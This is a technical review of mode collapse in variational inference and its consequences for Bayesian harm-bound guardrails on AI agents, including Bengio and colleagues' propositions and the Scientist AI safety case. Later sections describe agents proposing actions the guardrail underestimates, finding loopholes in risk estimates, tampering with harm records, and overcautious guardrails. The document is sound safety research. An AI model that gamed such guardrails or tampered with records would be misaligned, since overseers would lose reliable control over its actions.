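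The behaviour changes around $T=R^2$. Above this temperature, the means repel each other to opposite sides of the origin, and any small difference in their positions along the line between the peaks grows. Below it, each mean goes to the peak on its own side of the boundary. The schedule keeps $T$ above $R^2=9$ for about 13 time units.

A wide start without annealing gives the means much less time to separate. The variances shrink towards the current temperature, so at $T=1$ they fall from 90 to 9 in 2.4 time units. The repulsion is proportional to $T$ divided by the variance, so it starts 90 times weaker than in the annealed run. This weak repulsion explains why both components still collapsed onto one peak when the researchers held the variances at a large value.

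### Starting temperature and cooling speed

How often annealing works depends on the starting temperature $T_0$ and the length of the schedule $t_0$. Fogliani and colleagues estimate that the hot phase multiplies the initial difference between the two values of $m$ by $e^I$, where

$$I=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sqrt{1-\kappa}}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{0.85}-\frac{R}{\sqrt{T_0}}\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\log T_0}{t_0}.$$

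Here $\kappa$ is the cooling rate, and they chose the constant 0.85 to match their experiments. If the difference is still below $2\times0.077$ at the end of the hot phase, both means go to the same peak. For random starts in 512 dimensions, the formula gives these probabilities of collapse:

| Starting temperature | Over 25 time units | Over 50 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62% | 23% |
| 90 | 17% | 1% |
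| 9,000 | 40% | 6% |

Starting at a temperature of 15 leaves too little time above $R^2$. Starting at 9,000 spends too long at temperatures where the means separate slowly, then cools too quickly through the range just above $R^2$, where they separate fastest. The formula matched the experiments very well for hot starts but less well for starts close to $R^2$, so the figures for 15 are rougher.

Because $R$ is usually unknown in practice, Fogliani and colleagues recommend raising the starting temperature and lengthening the schedule together, so that the cooling rate does not increase. In 10,000 dimensions, where restarts are hopeless, the formula gives a 5% chance of collapse for a starting temperature of 90 and a schedule of 50 time units.

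The same trade-off appeared when training could adjust the weights of $q$, although one weight often vanished if annealing started very hot and followed a short schedule. It also appeared in a normalizing flow fitted to a 128-dimensional version of the target, with 200 runs for each setting. Without annealing, the flow collapsed in every run, even though it could represent both peaks. A target with five peaks, one of weight 0.5 and four of 0.125, gave similar results.

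Annealing can therefore find a peak that no earlier run has visited. However, all the peaks in these tests had the same width, and tempering shifts weight away from narrow peaks. Suppose two separated Gaussian peaks in 20 dimensions have equal weight, but one has half the standard deviation of the other. At $T=2$ the narrow peak has $2^{-10}$ times the weight of the wide one, or about 0.1% of the tempered target. Training can drop the narrow peak at that stage and then have almost no samples near it when the temperature reaches 1.

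### Mixture families and boosting

The mean-field collapse theorems do not apply if $q$ can be a mixture. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting Variational Inference*, note that a mixture with enough Gaussian components can come arbitrarily close to any continuous density. But fitting all the components at once is a non-convex problem, and the result is sensitive to the starting values. According to *Bayesian Inversion, Uncertainty Analysis and Interrogation using Boosting Variational Inference* (2023), the weights of all but one component can become negligible.

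Boosting adds the components one at a time. Given the current approximation $q$, it forms

$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-a)\,q+a\,h,$$

where $h$ is a new component and $a$ is its weight. For small $a$, the reverse KL changes by approximately

$$a\left(\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]-\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]\right).$$

The change is most negative when $h$ is concentrated where the ratio $p/q$ is largest. The unknown $p(x)$ cancels between the two averages. Guo and colleagues use this approximation to choose $h$ and then find the best $a$, which is a convex problem in one variable.

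In *Variational Boosting*, Miller, Foti and Adams (2016) optimize the new component and its weight together, using the full ELBO. Earlier components keep their positions and shapes, but their weights shrink to make room. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* also has steps that take the new component's weight from a single existing component and leave the other weights unchanged.

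Suppose the first fit to the one-dimensional posterior with peaks at −5 and 5 is $\mathcal N(-5,1)$. Adding $\mathcal N(5,1)$ with weight 0.3 would make $q$ exact, but the optimizer has to find that component. The log-ratio of $p$ to $q$ is $\log(0.7+0.3e^{10\theta})$. At $\theta=-4$ its slope is about $10^{-17}$, too small to guide a component that starts there toward the peak on the right. For a component that starts at 1, the slope is almost 10. Boosting is similar to restarting, except that it discourages the new component from settling where $q$ already fits well. It still needs starting points from which the optimizer can reach the missing peak.

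### Convergence and degenerate components

Guo and colleagues show that the excess reverse KL falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps if each step finds the best possible component and weight. The proof also requires every density to stay above some constant $b>0$, which is impossible on an unbounded space. They suggest working on a bounded region that contains most of the posterior, but $b$ can still be extremely small there. On the interval from −10 to 10, for example, the density of $\mathcal N(-5,1)$ falls to about $10^{-49}$. The smoothness bound in the proof is proportional to $1/b$, so with $b$ this small the proof gives almost no useful guarantee for a realistic number of steps.

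*Boosting Variational Inference: An Optimization Perspective* (Locatello, Khanna and colleagues, 2018) connects the method to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard tool of convex optimization, to study its convergence.

Another difficulty is that the approximation for small $a$ contains only an average over $h$ and has no term that favors spreading $h$ out. If the current $q$ is the wide moment-matched Gaussian from the earlier example, $p/q$ is highest near $\theta=5.3$, and the best $h$ is a point mass there. If $q$ is $\mathcal N(-5,1)$, the ratio keeps rising beyond the peak at 5, so the best $h$ moves off to infinity, where $p$ is tiny but $q$ is far smaller. The exact ELBO would rule out both components because it includes the entropy of the new mixture.

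A common remedy is to add a term that favours wider components. Campbell and Li (2019) show in *Universal Boosting Variational Inference* that such terms can make boosting fail. They replace reverse KL with the Hellinger distance, whose square is $1-\int\sqrt{p\,q}\,d\theta$, and prove convergence to the best approximation in the mixture family for any target. Their proof assumes that each search comes close to the best new component, which includes the difficult task of finding any missing mode.

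### Combining separate runs

If restarts have found several peaks, one can combine the fits into a mixture. Suppose the fits $q_k$ do not overlap and have weights $v_k$ in the mixture. Then

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\sum_k v_k\left(\mathrm{ELBO}_k-\log v_k\right),$$

which is highest when $v_k$ is proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{ELBO}_k)$. These weights are correct if each fit matches its peak exactly. For the peaks at −5 and 5, they come out as 0.7 and 0.3, and the combined $q$ equals $p$.

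Errors in the fits carry over to the weights. In the earlier example, one component had 75% of the posterior and a fitting error of 1.5 nats, while the other had 25% and an error of 0.2 nats. Weighting by $\exp(\mathrm{ELBO})$ gives them 45% and 55%. Averaging $p(\theta,x)/q_k(\theta)$ over draws from each fit would in principle recover 75% and 25%, because this average estimates the total mass under each peak, but a poor fit makes the average noisy.

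Finding the same peak more than once also distorts the result. If two runs find the peak at −5 and one finds the peak at 5, treating them as three separate peaks gives the left peak 82% instead of 70%. Repeats therefore have to be removed first. A peak that no run found gets no weight, and its share goes to the others.

### Stacking by predictive score

In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2022) instead use stacking, which chooses the weights that give the mixture the best predictions for held-out observations, usually left out one at a time. Including the same fit twice does no harm, because dividing its weight between the two copies leaves the predictions unchanged. Stacking can also predict better than the exact posterior when the model is wrong.

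But stacking weights do not estimate posterior probabilities. In the earlier coin example, with eight heads in ten tosses, the posterior gave 0.57 to the fair coin and 0.43 to the one that lands heads 80% of the time. Stacking chooses the mixture that best predicts the tosses, which has an 80% chance of heads, so it gives the biased coin a weight of 1 and the fair coin a weight of 0. The fair coin's prior probability of 0.9 does not affect these weights. Someone who wants good forecasts may accept this, but stacking weights can't replace posterior weights in an upper bound on harm.

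### Rotating the coordinates

Rotational variational inference, the method that kept both peaks of the Old Faithful posterior, jointly fits a mean-field $q$ and a rotation of the coordinates. If the posterior has two equal, unit-variance peaks at $(-m,-m)$ and $(m,m)$, rotating by 45 degrees puts the whole separation into one variable. A mean-field $q$ in the new coordinates can then match the posterior exactly.

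Sheng and colleagues prove that this works for any two Gaussian peaks with the same covariance matrix if the line between their centres lies along one of the matrix's principal axes. Otherwise, the method may not be able to keep both peaks and also represent their correlations. Suppose two equal peaks are very far apart in $\theta_1$ only, and each has unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. Keeping both peaks requires coordinates in which $q$ ignores the correlation, which gives a reverse KL divergence of 0.83 nats. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees lets $q$ fit one peak perfectly but drops the other, which gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Because this is lower, the best rotated fit loses half of the posterior mass.

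The measured weights were uneven too. On the Old Faithful data, the less favoured peak had an average weight of 0.30 over five runs, instead of the correct 0.5. On a simulated mixture with 1,000 observations, its average weight was 0.27.

Sheng and colleagues leave a general remedy for more than two components to future work. Three distant peaks at the corners of a right triangle show why this case is difficult. An independent $q$ that covers all three peaks must also put mass at the fourth corner of the rectangle, where $p$ has almost none, so reverse KL is lower when $q$ drops a peak. The rotation also doesn't search for peaks. Training still uses samples from $q$, and Sheng and colleagues recommend several random starts.

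### Benchmarks for samplers

In *Beyond ELBOs*, Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared variational and Monte Carlo methods on the same targets. To measure mode collapse, they divided some targets into known modes and scored how evenly each method's samples covered them. The score is 0 if every sample comes from one mode and 1 if all modes appear equally often.

For two of the targets, they trained a generative model on images, either of handwritten digits or of clothing, and used its distribution as $p$. The modes were the ten classes of image. Selected results were:

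| Method | Digits: coverage | Digits: ELBO | Clothing: coverage | Clothing: ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.00 | −14 | 0.00 | −58 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.16 | −7 | 0.22 | −18 |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | 0.82 | −156 | 0.62 | −2,618 |
| Langevin diffusion | 0.95 | −875 | 0.61 | −16,228 |

The two methods with the highest ELBOs had the worst coverage. Part of the ELBO gap arises because the diffusion methods report a looser bound. Missing nine of ten equal modes lowers the ELBO by only 2.3 nats, which other errors can easily outweigh.

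A sampler can also get a high coverage score while missing a mode. One that produced nine digits equally often and never produced the tenth would score 0.954, slightly more than the best result in the table.

On mixtures with 15 and 40 components, every method except the mean-field Gaussian found all the modes in two dimensions, but only the diffusion methods avoided collapse in 50 and 200 dimensions. Sequential Monte Carlo has a resampling step that duplicates samples with high weights. When Blessing and colleagues removed this step, the method covered more modes but its ELBO fell. A wider starting distribution also increased mode coverage and lowered the ELBO in methods that combine variational inference with Monte Carlo.

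Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025) try to make such tests more systematic in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*. They propose varying the dimension and the distance between modes separately, and checking whether a sampler recovers the modes' relative weights.

In the benchmark, when Blessing and colleagues knew which region contained the target's mass, they set the width of the starting distribution to match it. Someone with a real posterior may not know how far away its modes are. The coverage scores therefore measure how well a method finds and keeps modes within a region specified in advance, which is easier than finding modes in an unexpected place.

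## Harm bounds when the true theory is missing from the posterior

None of these methods guarantees that $q$ includes every mode. Losing a hypothesis with 2% of the posterior weight changes the predicted probability of any event by at most two percentage points, which matters little for many forecasts. An upper bound on the probability of harm can change far more, because it depends on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

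*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the possible harm exceeds a limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a broader proposal, lets people's tolerance for risk determine that limit. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* motivates the bounds by listing "confidently wrong predictions about the harm that some actions could yield" among the things that would be unacceptable from a superintelligent AI.

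### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues start from a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. Suppose nine of ten members estimate a 1% probability that an action does harm, and the tenth estimates 80%. The average is 8.9%, which is under a 10% limit, even though the tenth member may be correct. The highest estimate is a safe upper bound, because the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it.

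Real theories differ in plausibility, and someone can invent a theory that predicts catastrophe for almost any action. A usable bound therefore has to exclude theories with very little posterior weight without excluding the true one. This is possible only if there is a limit to how much weight the true theory can lose through misleading data.

### How low the true theory's weight can fall

Suppose the coin from the first section is the biased one, which lands heads 80% of the time and has a prior weight of 0.1. The inverse of its weight starts at 10. It falls to 6.625 if the first toss is heads and rises to 23.5 if the toss is tails, so the average after one toss is $0.8\times6.625+0.2\times23.5=10$, the same as before.

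This is true in general. Let $p_t(i)$ be the exact posterior weight of theory $i$ after $t$ observations, let $P_i(z)$ be the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(i^*)}=\frac{\sum_j p_t(j)\,P_j(z)}{p_t(i^*)\,P_{i^*}(z)} .$$

To average over $z$, multiply by $P_{i^*}(z)$, which cancels the same factor in the denominator, and add up over all $z$. The numerator then adds up to 1, which leaves $1/p_t(i^*)$. (The average is lower if some observations are impossible under the true theory.) A process whose average never rises is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So if $P(i^*)$ is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

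$$p_t(i^*)\ \ge\ \delta\,P(i^*)\quad\text{at all times } t .$$

For the biased coin and $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior weight never falls below 0.5%, however many times the coin is tossed. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this weight to a share price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying now and selling at that point, which is impossible if the average price never rises.

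No better general limit exists. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1. The only other theory predicts a 1 with certainty and makes the same predictions as the true theory about all later observations. A 1 appears in 5% of cases. The true theory's weight then falls to about 0.0005, and later data never restore it.

### Three harm bounds

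Let $h_i$ be the probability, under theory $i$, that a proposed action does harm, and let $p_t(i)$ be the theory's posterior weight at time $t$. Proposition 3.3 of the paper assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution and theories that all make different predictions. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory, which eventually has the largest weight. From that point on, the guardrail can use the harm probability of the theory with the largest product $p_t(i)h_i$ as the bound. That theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its weight is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large as the true theory's. But a user can't tell when that point has been reached, and so can't be sure that the bound is valid yet.

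Independence is also unrealistic, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Proposition 4.3 does without this assumption. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all actions,

$$h_{i^*}\ \le\ \sup_i\frac{p_t(i)\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

The bound holds when the true theory's weight is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, because its own term is then at least $h_{i^*}$. The drawback is the small divisor. If $\delta=0.05$ and the true theory's prior weight is 0.2, the divisor is 0.01, and a theory with 90% of the posterior that gives an action a 1% chance of harm raises the bound to at least 0.90.

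Proposition 4.5 avoids the division by using a plausible set. Rank the theories by posterior weight, $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and include the $n$th if

$$w_n\ \ge\ \alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n).$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the α in α-divergences.) The set is always finite. For example, if the top theory has a weight of 0.9 and $\alpha=0.01$, the set has at most 11 members.

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1, so every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory therefore stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, and

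$$h_{i^*}\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}h_i$$

at all times and for all actions at once. An agent therefore can't defeat the exact bound by searching for actions that it underestimates.

All three bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a positive prior weight. If it is missing, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two candidate theories, such as a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, where the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. In other cases, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the true distribution of the observations, but a theory that predicts observations well can still be wrong about harm.

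### Earlier work on pessimism

The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). In that paper, an AI imitates a human demonstrator, and its theories are models of how that person acts. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, using 531,441 models and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

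Cohen and colleagues advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they offer no general method for estimating that weight. Starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice can help, because the posterior at the end of that period can serve as the new prior. This works poorly if most of the models behave almost alike during that period. Reducing $\alpha$ also weakens their limit on requests for help, because their upper bound on the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities grows as $1/\alpha^3$.

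Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, construct an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world models. It adds models from most to least probable until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. They prove that for $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent is unlikely to cause a given kind of event for the first time unless a human mentor chooses the action. The result applies even to catastrophes the designers cannot describe, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognize them.

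The proof relies on a copy of the true world model, changed only so that all reward stops after the event. Until the event happens, the copy and the original fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, and a high enough $\beta$ keeps the copy among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact method is intractable. An approximation could easily drop the copy, because the copy may have little weight and fits the data no better than the original.

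### A dropped theory and a spurious one

Suppose the exact posterior contains three theories, and an agent proposes two actions:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm from action 1 | Harm from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The guardrail uses Proposition 4.5 with $\alpha=0.01$ and blocks any action whose bound exceeds 0.1. All three theories are in the plausible set, so the bound is 0.90 for action 1, which the guardrail blocks, and 0.05 for action 2, which it allows. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior would allow both, since the average harm from action 1 is only 0.031. A guardrail that used Cohen and Hutter's rule with $\beta=0.95$ would also allow both, because theories A and B alone cover 98% of the posterior.

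Now suppose the approximate posterior drops C and rescales the other two weights. By the rule from the first section, its reverse KL is only 0.020 nats. The bound for action 1 falls to 0.05, so the guardrail allows the action.

Suppose instead that $q$ keeps A, B and C, scales their weights by 0.98, and gives the remaining 0.02 to a spurious theory D, under which action 2 does harm with probability 0.95. This costs 0.020 nats of forward KL, and the guardrail blocks a safe action:

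| Posterior used | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90, block | 0.05, allow |
| C dropped | 0.05, allow | 0.05, allow |
| D added | at least 0.90, block | 0.95, block |

The weak bound of Proposition 4.3 would still block action 1 after the loss of C. With a divisor of 0.01, the bound falls from 1.8 to 0.92. But it would also block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm under theory A.

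### Silent errors and false alarms

A reader can't tell from a bound of 0.05 for action 1 that a theory is missing. A record of past harms might not help either, because across many unrelated decisions with these numbers, 3.1% of the actions would do harm, which is less than the reported 5%. But within a single decision, the risk is concentrated in theory C, which has a 2% chance of being true. If it is true, action 1 does harm nine times out of ten.

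Even a harmful outcome may not correct the error. Under the exact posterior, one such outcome would raise the weight of C from 2% to 58%. But if $q$ gives C a weight of exactly zero and each update starts from the previous weights, C stays at zero. The outcome instead raises the weight of B from 8% to 31%, and the bound remains 0.05 however often the harm recurs. Refitting $q$ to all the data might recover C, which would by then have most of the exact posterior weight.

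A false alarm is easier to notice, because the guardrail blocks an action that somebody wanted. It is also easier to check, since with a computable likelihood one can compare D with A directly, find that D has almost no posterior weight, and remove it. One can't make the same comparison for C until someone has thought of it.

False alarms can still lead to unsafe decisions, because operators who see many of them may loosen the guardrail instead of investigating each one. To let action 2 through while D is present, they would have to raise the limit to at least 0.95, which also lets action 1 through if C is the worst theory for it. They could instead raise $\alpha$ until D leaves the plausible set, but C would leave as well, because its weight is now 0.0196 and D's is 0.02.

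A spurious theory with enough weight can also push a real one out of the plausible set. If D had more than half of $q$, for example, the weight of C would fall below 0.01 and C would be excluded. Spurious weight does much less damage when it is spread thinly over many theories. Ten spurious theories with weights of 0.002 each would all fall below the threshold and not affect the bound.

Which of the two errors is worse also depends on how a system uses the probabilities. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a base model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an exact Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions people would never take, because it cannot rule them out in a new situation. An agent that seeks reward can then choose those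 actions at only a small penalty. Here the excess probability is itself unsafe, while in a harm bound it mostly causes false alarms. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator described above, though that too is intractable.

### How accurate the approximation has to be

Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem, but their proof leads to a simple sufficient condition. Suppose that at all times and for every theory,

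$$q_t(i)\ \ge\ e^{-K}p_t(i),$$

so that $q$ never understates a weight by more than a factor of $e^K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's exact weight stays at or above $\delta P(i^*)$, so its weight under $q$ stays at or above $e^{-K}\delta P(i^*)$. The guarantee therefore survives if the guardrail builds the plausible set from $q$ and

$$\alpha\ <\ e^{-K}\,\delta\,P(i^*).$$

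Only the true theory has to satisfy the condition on $q$, but since nobody knows which theory is true, it is safest to require it of every theory. The harm probabilities $h_i$ must also be correct. If each can be too low by at most $\varepsilon$, adding $\varepsilon$ to the bound accounts for the error.

With $\delta=0.05$ and a prior weight of 0.2, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01 if the posterior is exact. If $q$ may understate weights tenfold, $\alpha$ must be below 0.001, which admits more theories and causes more false alarms. Adding D to the example gives $K=0.020$, which hardly changes the required $\alpha$. Dropping C makes $K$ infinite, so no positive $\alpha$ is small enough.

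A small KL divergence in either direction doesn't guarantee a small $K$. The reverse KL was only 0.020 nats when $K$ was infinite. Forward KL does rule out an infinite $K$, but it allows very large ones. Suppose a theory has 1% of the exact posterior, $q$ gives it a weight of $w$, and $q$ rescales the rest correctly. The forward KL is then

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{w}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{1-w}.$$

Solving for $w$ gives the lowest weight that each value of the divergence allows:

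| Forward KL (nats) | Lowest weight of the 1% theory | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0062 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000017 | 11 |

The forward KL has to be below about 1.4 times a rare theory's correct weight to guarantee that the approximation gives the theory at least a tenth of that weight. For a theory with a weight of one in ten thousand, the limit is about 0.00014 nats. Inference networks trained on simulated data provide even less assurance, because the divergence for the observed data can be much larger than the average that training minimizes.

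If the likelihood is computable, one can avoid shrinking $\alpha$ by drawing many theories from $q$, calculating prior times likelihood for each distinct one, and building the plausible set from the exact ratios between these products. This removes the excess weight on spurious theories and gives all sampled theories their correct relative weights. Leaving theories out of the sample can only reduce the sum in the plausible-set condition. So if the true theory is in the sample and its exact weight is at least $\alpha$, it is in the set.

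The sample may still miss the true theory. If $q$ gives it a weight of $1.7\times10^{-7}$, as in the last row of the table, the sample must contain about 18 million independent draws to have a 95% chance of including it. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

### Duplicate theories and rival accounts of harm

A theory can drop out of the plausible set even when the posterior is exact. Suppose C's weight of 0.02 is split equally among four equivalent versions, each with a weight of 0.005. With $\alpha=0.01$, none of them is in the set, and the bound for action 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.05. Including them requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.005 or lower, whereas any value up to 0.02 was low enough before the split. The network with ten tanh units has 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings, so $\alpha$ would have to be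 billions of times smaller.

Proposition 4.5 allows duplicate theories, but its guarantee depends on the prior weight of a single version of the true theory. Merging duplicates, as a posterior over functions does, solves this problem, provided the merged theories agree about both harm and the data.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of two theories that differ on what $H=1$ means. Under the true theory, it means that harm has occurred, while under the rival it means that a recording system has registered harm. While the recording system works, the theories make identical predictions, so more data do not change the ratio of their weights or help the true theory overtake its rival. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both in the plausible set during that time. If tampering with the records is also harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

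Merging these two theories because they fit the data equally well would remove this protection, as would using an approximation that kept only the rival. If tampering succeeded, the recorded data would fit the rival better, and the true theory would lose weight, perhaps a great deal.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an artificial problem, the "exploding bandit", in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and an unknown vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are worth a point. The reward is the arm's total points plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible vectors corresponds to one theory, and all theories start with equal weight.

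If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are thus both what the agent seeks and what causes harm. The threshold is roughly the average value of the best arm. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, using several limits on the probability of harm:

| Guardrail | Result |
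|---|---|
| Harm probability under the true theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, frequent deaths |
| Proposition 4.5, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
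| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost every arm, few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low $\alpha$ |

The deaths under the cheating guardrail show that a limit of 0.1 is lenient for repeated decisions. If every step had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of full-length episodes would include one. Raising $\alpha$ increased the reward at first, but at a limit of 0.1, frequent early deaths eventually reduced it. The researchers note that Proposition 3.3 doesn't strictly apply here, because the observations are not independent and different vectors can describe the same rewards.

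The guarantee is useful only for the smallest values of $\alpha$ in this range. With a prior weight of 1/1,024, Proposition 4.5 guarantees a valid bound with probability at least $1-1{,}024\alpha$, which is zero or negative unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. A 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms and no explosions, the bound held much more often than the guarantee required when $\alpha$ was large. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, for which a valid bound matters less.

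The experiment does not test approximation error. With 1,024 theories and Gaussian noise, a computer can update every weight exactly with Bayes' theorem, and Bengio and colleagues describe no learned approximation. They estimated the explosion threshold by simulation, but that does not affect the posterior. The deaths at high $\alpha$ therefore come from a plausible set that is too small, not from errors in $q$.

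A mean-field approximation of the ten values would be a simple way to add such errors. Suppose many pulls of one arm have shown that exactly one of features 1 and 2 is worth a point, with equal probability. The explosion threshold is 5 and the limit on harm is 0.1. Arm X has feature 1 and three features known to be worth a point each, so its average reward is either 3 or 4. Arm Y has features 1 and 2 and two other features known to be worth a point each, so its average reward is certainly 3. The chance of an explosion is 2.3% if the average is 3 and 16% if it is 4.

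With the exact posterior, the guardrail blocks X and allows Y. A mean-field fit by reverse KL keeps only one of the two possibilities. If it keeps the one in which feature 2 has the point, the guardrail allows X, despite a 50% chance that the true risk is 16%. A mean-field fit by forward KL also gives a quarter of its weight to the impossible case in which both features have a point. Arm Y would then have an average reward of 4, so the guardrail blocks both arms.

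### Overcaution, search and loopholes

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of their open problems. Their bounds limit how far a guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it. However much data is available, some simple theory may fit all of it and still predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues suggest bringing in a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter did.

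They suggest approximating the posterior with amortized inference, including the GFlowNets that Deleu and others trained on causal graphs, and using MCMC as a complement. They also ask whether bounds could work with partial explanations, since a full theory of the world is too large to handle. People do something similar when they imagine a few ways a risky decision could go wrong.

Another problem is finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action, for which they again propose amortized sampling, possibly at a low temperature. One version would sample theories in proportion to posterior weight times harm probability, the product in Proposition 3.3. This target is the posterior after learning that the action did harm. In the three-theory example, C has only 2% of the ordinary posterior but 58% of the new target for action 1. Dropping C would then increase the reverse KL by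 0.87 nats instead of 0.020, though the sampler would still have to reach C during training.

Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct conservatively for errors in the learned predictor, and how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. In their 2026 safety proposal, they allow a margin for approximation error. But a fixed margin would have to be at least 0.05 to block action 1 after C is lost, and it would then also block almost every other action with a bound of 0.05. A capable agent makes the problem worse because it can compare many possible actions. The guardrail lets through actions that look dangerous only under a dropped theory, and an agent that gains from such actions may learn to propose them more often.

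## What the 2026 Scientist AI safety case assumes about posterior accuracy

The harm bounds above assume an exact posterior, but the 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues concerns a network that only approximates one. The network is meant to predict honestly without having goals. It is the core of "Scientist AI", a system that LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing. Whether the safety case holds depends partly on which errors the network still makes before training reaches the exact posterior.

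### A target that only the posterior reaches

The Predictor is a network that takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ in ordinary language and returns $Q(y\mid x)$, its probability that $y$ is true. Its target is $p(y\mid x)$, the exact posterior probability given a prior and a fixed dataset. Under Requirement 3.34, the training objective $J$ must be zero at $Q=p$ and positive everywhere else. A later requirement makes $J$ a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, with some minimum weight on queries about harm. The paper doesn't specify a particular objective.

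Forward KL, reverse KL and trajectory balance all meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine the direction of the errors before training reaches the optimum. It doesn't determine the direction even for a single loss, since trajectory balance did far worse on the five-variable causal graphs when trained on-policy.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wanted a unique optimum for a different reason. If several answers were equally good, a hidden agent inside the network could choose among them to influence the world. A unique optimum removes that choice at the end of training, but it doesn't determine which errors the Predictor makes before then.

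### Epistemic caution

The accuracy argument is meant to establish a property called epistemic caution (Definition 4.2). Given a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if $Q<\rho/2$ while $p>\rho$. This rule covers small probabilities, and a mirror-image rule covers probabilities near 1. The Predictor is cautious at level $\rho$ if the share of deployment queries on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

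In the three-theory example, the average probability of harm from action 1 was 0.031 under the exact posterior. It falls to 0.013 if $q$ drops theory C, which has 2% of the weight. Whether this counts as a failure depends on $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Is $Q=0.013$ below $\rho/2$? | Is $p=0.031$ above $\rho$? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.03 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | Yes | No | No |

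The error counts as a failure only when $\rho$ is between about 0.027 and 0.031. An underestimate can't be a failure at any level unless $p$ is more than twice $Q$. Every failure at level $\rho$ also requires an error larger than $\rho/2$, and dropping a theory changes any probability by at most that theory's weight. So a test at $\rho=0.1$ can't detect the loss of a theory with less than 5% of the posterior. The full definition requires caution at every $\rho$, so checking it would eventually expose the loss of C.

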